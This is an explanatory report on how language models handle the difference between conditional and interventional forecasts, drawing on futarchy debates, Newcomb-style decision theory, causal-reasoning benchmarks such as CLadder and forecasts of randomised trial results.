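A small change of grammar can turn a statement about evidence into one about effects. The indicative conditional "If Congress paused AI training last night, something terrible has happened" is a reasonable inference. In the subjunctive, "If Congress had paused AI training last night, something terrible would have happened," it sounds like a warning against pauses.

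Questions about the future work in a similar way. "If a pause happens" leaves open why it happens, so it suggests a conditional forecast. "If we pause" names the people acting, but a legislator could still say "if we pause, it will be because something has gone badly wrong". "If we were to pause" comes closest to P(Y | do(X)), because it suggests changing one thing while leaving the rest of the present as it is. But this wording isn't reliable either, because people also use it just to mark an event as unlikely, as in "if an earthquake were to hit".

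No published study appears to have put the same question to language models in all three wordings. *If Probable, Then Acceptable* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) comes closest. It tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on 144 conditional sentences about everyday situations. In one situation, Nicole has sensitive skin and wants a tan. The models estimated how likely she was to get sunburned, supposing that she sunbathed. Separately, they rated how probable and how acceptable the whole sentence was: "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned."

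Most of the models did not treat the probability of the sentence simply as P(B | A), because the relevance of the first half to the second also affected their ratings. At the same conditional probability, the larger Qwen model rated a sentence about 30 points out of 100 higher when its first half supported the second than when the two were unrelated. For the larger Llama model, this difference was almost zero with a plain prompt but about 19 points when the prompt included three examples. Orth and colleagues found that people combine probability and relevance more consistently than the models do.

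A model asked "how likely is it that if we pause, there will be a disaster?" might therefore mix P(disaster | pause) with an impression of whether pauses lead to disasters. That would pull the answer below 62%, and the user couldn't see why. But the models tested were older, and none of the comparisons were between observing an event and bringing it about.

*Caliper* (2026) reports the effect of replacing meaningful variable names with neutral ones, without changing the grammar, in questions from CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. On interventional questions, the average accuracy of five small open models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Their accuracy on observational questions stayed at about 51%, hardly better than guessing. The models' apparent skill at reasoning about interventions evidently came partly from familiarity with the subject matter.

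Unambiguous wording is no guarantee either: two models misread Potash's battery question, although it asked what would happen if someone set the charging speed.

### The same problem in prediction markets

People who bet on conditional questions ran into this difficulty long before language models existed. In a conditional prediction market, a trader might pay $0.12 for a contract that pays $1 if the outcome occurs and refunds the $0.12 if the condition never comes true. The trader can make or lose money only if the condition holds, so the price settles near P(Y | X).

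Hanson proposed a form of government called *futarchy*, which would use such markets to choose policies. One market would estimate national welfare if the government adopts a policy, and another would estimate it if the government rejects the policy. The government would then choose the option with the higher estimate.

The no-fly-zone market in the first section illustrated dynomight's objection that a price can reflect what a decision reveals instead of what it causes. The outcome can also cause the decision. For example, a climate treaty might do nothing, and become law only because emissions rose, the climate changed in frightening ways and voters demanded action. Betting on a decision made next month and an outcome two years away prevents the outcome from causing the decision, but it does not remove confounders. In another of dynomight's examples, a billionaire who may hate a company's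 chief executive has just bought the company. Firing the executive, who is terrible at the job, would help the company. But the firing would still be bad news for shareholders, because it would suggest that the new owner plans to ruin the company out of spite.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, so your overall estimate is 40%. You can buy a contract that pays $1 for heads. Before the flip, a machine scans the coin and cancels the bet, with a refund, if heads is the less likely side. The bet stands only if the coin is the 60% one, so the contract is worth $0.60 to you, even though you still think the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads if flipped. A market that cancels the bet when the price is low works like a cruder scanner, since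 other traders may know things about the coin that you don't.

The bias can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B because they will win if it turns out to always land heads and its price rises, and will get their money back if it turns out to always land tails and its price falls.

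Changing the payouts doesn't help, according to a theorem in the same post. Suppose two traders agree about everything that could happen if the bet goes ahead, but disagree about what the policy would do if the bet is cancelled. They expect the same payout from any contract, so no payout rule can give them a reason to bid differently.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson had already listed the problem as "decision selection bias" in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002. He replied directly to dynomight's coin example in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. By then Bolton Bailey had run the two-coin market as an experiment, revealing the nature of coin B a day before trading closed. Traders bid B far above A before the reveal, as dynomight predicted, but at the close the prices reflected what each coin would do.

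Dynomight responded with a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers settle the market at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that they reveal what coin B is. The settlement is therefore as likely to come before the reveal as after it. If it comes before, the organisers flip B, assuming it has the higher price, and get heads 59% of the time. If it comes after, they flip B only if it is the good kind. The chance of heads, given that they flip B, is

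0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

So traders should pay about 74 cents for B, and the organisers flip the wrong coin whenever they settle early. The mistake matters little here, since the coins differ by only one percentage point. But by the same arithmetic, traders would still price B above A if B's chance of being the good kind were as low as 43%.

Hanson concedes that prices are badly biased in both versions and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set a price, and someone then uses that information to decide. His remedy is to prevent new information from arriving between the price and the decision. Organisations can announce when they will decide, let insiders trade, and act on the prices at that moment. If nobody knows when the decision should be made, the market can include waiting as a third option at each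 point where a decision is possible.

This diagnosis also fits Claude Opus 5's forecast. Congress would vote weeks after the model gave its numbers, and by then it would know whether there had been news of a shock. If the model had had all the information Congress would have when it voted, a vote for a pause would have added little. FutureSearch narrows this gap in information by requiring that the decision come soon and that the prompt include the decider's context.

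*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's solution fails because markets create confounders of their own. Suppose a government asks a market whether to build an enormous bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The statue would waste half a billion dollars, but traders might believe that a market would approve it only when the economy was strong. They would then forecast high welfare given approval, and the market would approve the statue. Conversely, if traders take approval of a stimulus package as a sign that a crisis is coming, they will forecast low welfare given approval, and the market may reject a package that would have helped. A market on pausing AI training could fail in the same way.

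Who is right depends on how much traders know that is not yet in the price. If the final price reflected everything that every trader knew about the economy, approval of the bull would add no information and Hanson would be right. The essay argues that the bias is worst when markets are most useful, which is when information is scattered among many people whose individual estimates are poor. It has little evidence from real markets. Its best example is a set of conditional markets at Ford in the mid-2000s, in which employees overpriced unpopular car features, perhaps because they assumed that managers would only test a feature with some merit. The economists who studied those markets suggested another explanation, that Ford may have cancelled the contracts for untested features instead of paying zero.

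A model can answer whichever question the user asks, whereas the refund rule makes traders lose money if they price the effect of a policy and ignore what its adoption would reveal. But developers who train models on resolved conditional questions recreate the trader's incentives, because scoring on those questions rewards estimates of P(Y | X).

### Randomly rejecting proposals

Making some decisions at random, the remedy from the first section, is risky because a random choice may be a bad one. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less risky version, in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. Failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Hanson says this should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but admits that estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. He thinks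 the bias seldom reverses a decision. It does in an example about firing a chief executive, which he built as a worst case, but rarely in the variations he tried.

A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. It seems they would, unless adoption is otherwise almost certain. If traders give a proposal a 50% chance of adoption before the random step, a rejection has less than a 5% chance of being random. Otherwise it is an ordinary rejection, made for hidden reasons. If the chance of adoption is 99%, a rejection has an 83% chance of being random.

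In the pause example, suppose legislators randomly drop one in 20 of the pauses they would have passed. The forecast given a pause stays at 0.32, because random dropping doesn't change the kinds of worlds that lead to a pause. The forecast given no pause stays at about 0.07, because randomly dropped pauses account for only about one in 800 of the worlds without a pause. Pausing therefore still looks harmful. A separate market that counts only randomly dropped pauses would put the risk at 0.39, and comparing this with 0.32 correctly shows that pausing helps. But traders in that market would get their money back more than 99.8% of the time. The comparison would also measure the effect of a pause when legislators already want one, mostly after a shock, rather than its effect today.

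*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* criticises a slightly different scheme, in which a coin flip decides 5% of all proposals. If the market would adopt a policy in 90% of good times, this scheme lowers the figure only to 88%, so adoption remains nearly as strong a sign of good times. Counting only bets on the proposals that the coin decides would fix this, but it would make manipulation cheap. Suppose a contractor bids up the market that favours it, bets count 1% of the time, and officials otherwise follow the higher price in 80% of cases. The contractor could risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to break even.

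### Newcomb's problem

In some choices, philosophers defend treating one's own action as evidence. The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1 million in a second box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. You can take both boxes or only the second. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor has already done, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the second.

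Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, by jacktlab, quotes survey figures in which 39% of philosophers favour taking both boxes and 31% favour taking one. Among specialists in decision theory, 73% favour both and 20% favour one. A model that takes one box has therefore not obviously made a mistake.

Oesterheld and colleagues gave models problems of this kind in 2024. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, models that were more capable, both in general and at decision theory, were more likely to take one box. Epoch AI says that the group's benchmark, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 that ask for attitudes and have no correct answer. Current models get nearly all of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper,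 Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Claude Fable 5, where guessing would get about 40%. Weaker models may handle one decision theory much better than another. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, reports early results in which models scored 93.8% on questions about evidential decision theory and only 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory.

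In informal tests, all nine models that jacktlab asked in June 2025 took one box, as did all seven in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* in early 2026. When the second test cut the $1 million prize to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, but the others did not. With the smaller prize, taking both is worth slightly more on average even by evidential reasoning. Grok still took one box after calculating that it would earn about $991, against $1,010 for taking both.

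Models also seem to treat their choices as evidence when they play against others. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves.

Training can shift these attitudes, perhaps by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 on games against its own copies. Both copies gain if both cooperate, but each gains more by defecting, whatever the other does. The training compared each attempt with others in the same batch, and attempts that defected never scored below average. Afterwards, when asked an open question about which decision theory is correct, the model was 3.4 times as likely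 to name causal decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The games were much simpler than ordinary training, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

The smoking lesion problem is a more relevant test for policy advice because it has the same structure as the pause. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The lesion corresponds to the shock, smoking to the pause and cancer to the disaster. On a simple reading of evidential decision theory, even someone who enjoys smoking should give it up, because smoking is evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, six of the seven models chose to smoke, all but Kimi with high confidence, and Qwen declined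 to answer.

An agent can consistently take one box and smoke under *functional decision theory*, in which it chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. A good predictor has in effect already run the agent's procedure, while a lesion hasn't. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named this theory as their preference in 100 out of 100 runs. An accident in a data centre does not depend on how a legislator reasons about a vote, so the legislator should use the interventional forecast under both functional and causal decision theory. However, the smoking lesion is a famous puzzle with published answers, and a model that solves it may still give a legislator the conditional forecast when the question doesn't look like a puzzle.

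## Can models reason about interventions and counterfactuals when the causal structure is given?

A model can give a legislator the wrong forecast because it misread the question or reasoned incorrectly. Formal tests of causal reasoning check only the reasoning. Each question describes a small invented world, states what causes what and usually how often, and asks for one exactly defined quantity.

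### One question, step by step

The best-known of these tests is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its 10,112 yes-or-no questions cover Pearl's three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a paper on generating variants of benchmark questions, a program creates each CLadder question by choosing a causal graph and a type of question, calculating the answer with the rules of causal inference, and using a template to turn everything into English.

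One question concerns a married couple and an alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and what each of them does affects whether it rings. The probability of ringing is:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Husband sets it | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if her husband hasn't, and 24% of the time if he has. Leaving aside his influence on his wife, does the husband make the alarm more likely to ring by setting it?

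Jin and colleagues wrote a prompt that takes a model through such questions in six steps:

1. List the arrows in the graph. Here they run from husband to wife, from husband to alarm and from wife to alarm.
2. Identify the type of question. This one asks for a *natural direct effect*, the part of an effect that does not pass through something in between.
3. Write the question in symbols.
4. Collect the probabilities from the text.
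5. Derive a formula that contains only those probabilities.
6. Calculate.

The formula for the direct effect keeps the wife behaving as she would if her husband had not set the alarm, and averages the difference he makes:

0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

The result is positive, so the answer is yes. The question counts as imagining because it involves a case in which the husband has set the alarm but the wife acts as if he hadn't.

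The same couple can illustrate the difference between seeing and doing if we also assume that the husband sets the alarm on half of all nights. On nights when we see that the wife has set it, the husband has set it only 24% of the time, and the alarm rings with probability 0.62. On nights when we see that she hasn't, he has set it 75% of the time, and the alarm rings with probability 0.33. The observed difference in the probability of ringing is 0.29.

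Now suppose someone else decides whether she sets it. Her action is then no longer evidence about his, so he sets it half the time whether or not she does. By the adjustment formula, the alarm rings with probability 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.70 if she sets it and about 0.25 if she doesn't. The true effect of her setting it is therefore about 0.45, and the observed difference understates it by more than a third.

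But CLadder only accepts yes or no. When asked whether the wife makes the alarm more likely to ring, a model that confused seeing with doing would calculate a difference of 0.29 instead of 0.45, but would still answer yes and be marked correct.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 scored 62% on CLadder in 2023, not far above the 50% that guessing would get. The six-step prompt raised this to 70%, mostly by improving its answers about seeing. Vamosi and Forkert (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, compared these results with two open reasoning models from 2025:

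| Model | Seeing | Doing | Imagining | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | 63% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-4, six-step prompt | 83% | 67% | 62% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 91% | 77% | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 90% | 72% | 84% |

Some of the questions replace the variables with nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet", so general knowledge doesn't help. GPT-4 and the newer models performed almost the same on these questions as on the others.

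A CLadder question requires a model to extract a graph from English, choose a formula and do arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) asked questions without numbers. They told models which of two or three variables caused which, said that someone had set one of them by hand, and asked whether a given variable still caused a change in another. For example, if A causes B and someone sets B, changing A no longer changes B. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly about the situation before the intervention.

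When Kasetty and colleagues used random letters as variable names, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100%, depending on the graph and the intervention. LLaMA-2 scored between 16% and 69%. They also used real causes and effects that had probably appeared in the models' training data, to test whether a model would still report a familiar causal link after an intervention had cut it. The GPT models did about as well on these as on random letters. So by 2024, the best models could already apply the basic rule that an intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

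By 2026, the best models matched trained people on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when allowed to reason and 81.4% when not. Three graduate students had scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 CLadder questions.

### What does a high score on CLadder show?

Clarke and colleagues doubt that it shows causal reasoning at all. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, such as their length, the first two probabilities in the text and whether certain words appeared. It scored 87% on questions outside its training data, although it does not represent cause and effect.

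One of the shortcuts it found is to treat an action as evidence, which is the confusion this report examines. Many of the interventional questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some action, and ask whether taking the action would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two conditional probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. The random forest got 97% of these questions right, and a model that treated every action as evidence would do as well.

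The models may have learned such patterns from CLadder itself, since its questions have been copied widely online. Four open models that first scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions, and above 94% after 16,000. Clarke and colleagues also found that deleting the description of the causal graph from the questions lowered the scores of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the questions lacked probabilities needed for the calculation.

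Deleting the graph had only a small effect, but this could happen even if the models reason well. In the alarm question, the listed probabilities are nearly enough to infer the graph, because they show how the ringing depends on both people and how the wife's behaviour depends on the husband's. Scoring above chance without the probabilities is harder to explain by good reasoning. Common sense may have helped, since in one standard version of CLadder the topic alone is often enough to predict the answer.

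Two other results suggest that models do more than match patterns. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points from reasoning before it answered, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised superficial cues. On counterfactual questions in which causes determine their effects with certainty, GPT-5.5 got 94% right, while the random forest did no better than chance.

Clarke and colleagues report that every commercial model they tried scored about 50% on CounterBench, another test of counterfactual questions. That is the same as guessing, while the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79%. They conclude that the models' skill at CLadder doesn't generalise. But GPT-3.5-turbo did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is years newer and far more capable, and this suggests that something about the test hid the differences between them. One possible cause is that the models had to answer in one word. Another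 is ambiguous wording, which *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in both CounterBench and CLadder.

Recent models can probably do most of the calculations that CLadder requires, but CLadder is poor evidence of this. Potash's questions about interventions, described earlier, are better evidence because they required a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

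### A harder successor

Dai and colleagues generated 18 types of question, most requiring a numerical answer, about worlds with three to ten variables. They found that 58% of the questions about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered using a method for a lower level of causal reasoning, such as giving a conditional probability when asked about an intervention. They rejected many of these questions to reduce that share.

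GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, got 46% right overall. It averaged 53% on the six types of question about seeing, 46% on those about doing and 39% on those about imagining. These figures probably understate what it can do, because it scored only 33% to 36% on several types of yes-or-no question about the graph. Scores that far below guessing suggest a problem with the format of its answers or with how it read the questions.

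Comparing two of the types is more informative. GPT-5.4-mini was right 39% of the time when asked how much an outcome differed between cases where something had been observed and cases where it hadn't, and 58% of the time when asked how much the outcome would differ if someone brought that thing about. All five open models that Dai and colleagues tested without extra training also did better on the intervention questions.

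The alarm clock example shows why: a forecaster who sees that the wife has set the alarm must first work out what that reveals about her husband, while one who makes her set it can leave the husband's probability at 50%. When a question states the causal structure, the interventional forecast is often easier to calculate than the conditional one, so a model would not save effort by giving the conditional forecast instead.

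### Counterfactuals with a hidden fact

Answering a counterfactual question about a particular case requires three steps: inferring the hidden facts from what happened (*abduction*), changing one thing (*intervention*), and recomputing the outcome with the hidden facts unchanged (*prediction*).

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier tests of "counterfactual reasoning" left out the first step, which is to infer what is hidden. One such test had models add 27 and 62 in base 9 instead of base 10. This changes the rules but leaves nothing hidden to infer, so the question is about an intervention rather than a counterfactual.

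They therefore wrote short computer programs that each contain a hidden number. One program draws a whole number r between 2 and 8 and takes an input x. If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose someone ran the program with x = 10 and it returned −4. What would it have returned with x = 20?

1. *Infer the hidden fact.* With x = 10, the program returned r − 10. This was −4, so r was 6.
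2. *Change one thing.* Set x to 20 and leave r at 6.
3. *Recompute.* Since 20 is greater than 15 and 6 is not below 5, the program returns 20 × 6 = 120.

The matched interventional question gives r as 6 at the start, so only the last two steps remain. A model that skips the first step in the counterfactual version and assumes r is 3 will answer 23.

Vashishtha and colleagues also hid facts in arithmetic problems. In one, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays come to $353.88, and the question is what 11 would cost. Without the fee, six trays would cost $350.88, so the fee is 50 cents a tray and 11 trays cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93% of such problems when the text stated the fee and 69% when it didn't.

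The programs produced larger gaps. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were nearly perfect on the interventional versions. On the counterfactual versions, these are the percentages of questions answered exactly right:

| Type of program | o4-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches, like the example | 76% | 61% | 26% |
| Longer branches | 90% | 59% | 33% |
| Loops | 74% | 47% | 4% |
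| Three hidden numbers | 42% | 59% | 42% |

The reasoning model o4-mini got fewer than half of the counterfactuals right only on programs with three hidden numbers, though the paper's text suggests that reasoning models did that poorly overall.

Exact answers were also harder to give than the example suggests, because several hidden numbers can produce the same result. Many of the programs return only a remainder. If the program above returned the remainder after division by 3, it would give 2 for x = 10 whether r was 3 or 6. The correct answer for x = 20 would then have to list both 2 and 0, and a model that gave only one would fail. When incomplete lists get partial credit, o4-mini's score on simple branches rises from 76% to 91%.

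When Vashishtha and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found that it usually went wrong at the first step. Some models tried every possible hidden number, some got lost in unnecessary cases, and some picked a number arbitrarily because the problem looked too complex. The researchers also had o4-mini grade the reasoning of other models. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family made fewer calculation mistakes but were not better at planning the three steps.

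These grades are partly unfair. Under the instructions, a solution that began by trying every possible value of a hidden number got the lowest mark for planning. But the example has only seven possibilities, and trying them all is a good way to infer r. Hiding a number changes the kind of question but also makes it longer, and three hidden numbers create many more combinations. So the results show that these models had difficulty working backwards from an outcome to its hidden causes, but not that they misunderstood what a counterfactual is.

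No one appears to have published results on these programs for the leading models of 2026. Dai and colleagues also built hidden factors into their counterfactual questions, and GPT-5.4-mini answered 36% of the standard counterfactual questions correctly. It is a small model, though, and scored only 68% on ordinary conditional probabilities.

Advice about a future decision requires roughly the same three steps. To forecast how a pause on AI training would affect risk, a model should estimate from present evidence how likely it is that there has been a shock, change only whether there is a pause, and recompute the risk. A model that treats the pause as evidence revises its estimate of the shock after the second step. In the program, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude from the new input that r must have been a different number.

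### Do models know the frequencies?

Formal tests supply the probabilities, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually doesn't. The model then has to know or estimate them.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know how common things are in the United States. Its 169 tasks draw on ten large sources of data about subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. One task concerns how likely people of various ages are to have ever used marijuana. Harder tasks combine up to five characteristics. For example, a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke gives her body mass index and asks how likely she is to have diabetes.

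On the scale Plečko and colleagues use, 0 is no better than an uninformed guess and 100 is as close to the truth as the data can show. When asked directly for a probability, the best open models averaged 41 on questions that mentioned one characteristic and 33 on questions that mentioned several. When the researchers instead asked whether a person had the attribute, and read off the probability the model gave each answer, the best averages were 22 and 17.

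GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder tasks. But a hypothetical forecaster who ignored the condition, giving the true national average for each question regardless of the person's characteristics, would have scored 46. None of the models did clearly better than that, so their estimates of P(Y | X) were no clear improvement on perfect knowledge of P(Y). The models may still have used the condition, since they could have adjusted for age or sex but misjudged the size of the difference. They also had to estimate the average, which the hypothetical forecaster was given. Giving GPT-4.1 access to web search didn't help on the 11 tasks where it had scored 0.

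Plečko and colleagues argue that this undermines models' causal inferences too. The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem* implies that observed frequencies do not determine the effects of interventions without assumptions about what causes what. They add that causal assumptions do not determine those effects without the right frequencies either. So even a model with perfect causal rules may still get the wrong answer if it has the wrong frequencies.

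A wrong probability does not always lead to a wrong conclusion about an intervention. Suppose a model applies the adjustment formula correctly to the pause example, but uses 0.5 instead of 0.05 as the probability of a shock. Its estimates of the risk will be 0.265 with a pause and 0.325 without one. Both are far too high, but they still correctly imply that a pause lowers the risk, because it does so whether or not there has been a shock.

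When an action helps some people and harms others, a wrong estimate of each group's share of the population can reverse a model's advice. For example, a drug might raise the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in patients under 60 and lower it by 20 points in those 60 and older. If a quarter of patients are in the older group, giving the drug to everyone raises the recovery rate by 2.5 points. A model that puts that share at 40% will calculate a fall of 2 points and advise against the drug.

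The argument has two limits. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from early 2025, so current models may estimate the frequencies more accurately. A model also doesn't always have to derive an effect from frequencies. If a large randomised trial has measured a drug's effect in similar patients, a model that has learned the result can report it without information about how many people take the drug or why.

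### Can a model learn the effects of actions from text?

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that models trained on "passive, static corpora" learn which things occur together, P(Y | X), but not what follows from an action, P(Y | do(X)). They contrast language models with *world models*, systems that predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. These predictions are therefore about the effects of actions.

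The Causal Hierarchy Theorem seems to support this argument. For example, daily figures for ice cream sales and crime could be exactly the same as they are now even if ice cream made people violent.

The reply is that text contains much more than such figures. Scientists publish the results of experiments, manuals explain what happens when you press a button, and programmers describe how a change to their code broke it. The model doesn't intervene itself, but it reads reports by people who did. To accurately complete the sentence "Among patients randomly assigned to the drug, the share who recovered was", a model needs an estimate of P(recovery | do(drug)), even though the task is an ordinary conditional prediction about text. Text also states causal assumptions, such as that hot weather drives both ice cream sales and crime, and the theorem allows conclusions about interventions once such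 assumptions are available. Medical students also learn what most drugs do by reading, without running a trial.

I find nothing in the theorem that rules out learning about actions from text, and the test results count against the strong form of the claim.

GPT-4-turbo could identify what an intervention changes when the variables were labelled with random letters, so it can't have memorised the answers. Developers also now train models with reinforcement learning as well as on text. This rewards a model's own successful attempts at a task, but most of the tasks are in areas like mathematics and code, not public policy.

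Alaswad and colleagues concede that language models represent some facts about how the world works, and that a world model trained only on passive data could also mistake correlations for causes. In their own experiment, they described a game entirely in English. Agents that practised in a simulator of the game won about 79% of their games, while language models that had only the text won 11%. But the researchers had built the simulator from the English rules, so the text did contain what each action would do. The language models instead struggled to keep track of the game over many moves, and they had not had the agents' practice.

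A weaker version of the argument holds, because text covers the effects of actions very unevenly. It describes many trials of aspirin but no trial of a pause on AI training, so a model has to predict the effects of a pause from theory and loosely similar cases, as a human forecaster would. Text may also encourage models to see causes where there are none. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT models often claimed that one event had caused another when it hadn't. This may be because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated.

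### When nobody says which question it is

All the formal tests indicate, more or less openly, which quantity the model should calculate. Jin and colleagues' prompt for CLadder lists question types for the model to choose from. Dai and colleagues kept words that signal an intervention, such as "force", when they translated their questions into everyday English. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests also supply the information needed for the answer, so the model never has to judge whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion. More realistic tests are rare. Zhao and colleagues found few benchmarks that ask about interventions or counterfactuals in situations described in ordinary language, and those few mostly draw on common sense, Wikipedia and news stories instead of the records that doctors or lawyers work with.

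A legislative aide who asks how likely a disaster is "if Congress pauses AI training" provides no causal graph and no probability of a shock, and doesn't say whether to treat the pause as an observation or an intervention. Even a model that would score 95% on CLadder has to work all of this out before doing the kind of calculation CLadder tests.

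## Can models predict what real policies and treatments do?

To forecast the effect of a real treatment, a model needs knowledge that formal tests don't check, such as how unemployed people respond to coaching. Scoring the forecast requires knowing what the treatment actually did, and the best way to find out is a randomised trial. If a coin decides who receives coaching, confounders such as motivation will differ only by chance between those who get it and those who don't. The gap between their employment rates then estimates the *average treatment effect*:

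P(job | do(coaching)) − P(job | do(no coaching))

Researchers can use a trial to score an interventional forecast, even though events unfold only one way, because a trial gives different people different treatments. The results are estimates, which become more precise as the trial gets larger.

Published trials make a poor test, though, because the results may be in a model's training data. Researchers instead use unpublished trials, or trials whose results appeared after the model's *cut-off*, the date when its training data ends.

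### Early predictions of experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with American participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers with and without each treatment, and the difference was its predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memorization can't explain the result.

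Models seem to have gained this ability quickly. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts, but only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

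A high correlation shows that a forecaster ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right. Someone who always predicted exactly twice the true effect would have a perfect correlation of 1. GPT-4 came close to doing this. It overestimated effects by a factor of about two, according to the economist Bickley's comment on the published version of Hewitt and colleagues' study. An error of this kind matters a great deal when deciding whether a programme is worth its cost, but hardly at all when choosing the better of two messages.

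### Forecasting trials before their results are out

The most thorough test so far is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, November 2026). Vivalt gave six models plans that economists had registered before running their trials, describing the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they would measure. She then compared the models' forecasts with results that first became public in 2026, after each model's cut-off. The models could not search the web.

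Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. This produced 14,103 questions, most of which the finished papers did not answer. Vivalt could match 3,068 of them, from 39 papers, to a reported effect in comparable units. The main analysis uses the 1,459 questions, from 36 papers, where the result closely matched what the question was about. The trials cover subjects such as AI tutoring in schools, support for job seekers and saving in Kenya.

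Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare outcomes on different scales. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a programme that raises them by 3 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, with every paper weighted equally.

| Forecaster | Results since January (36 papers) | Since February (32 papers) | Since May (21 papers) |
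|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.035 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

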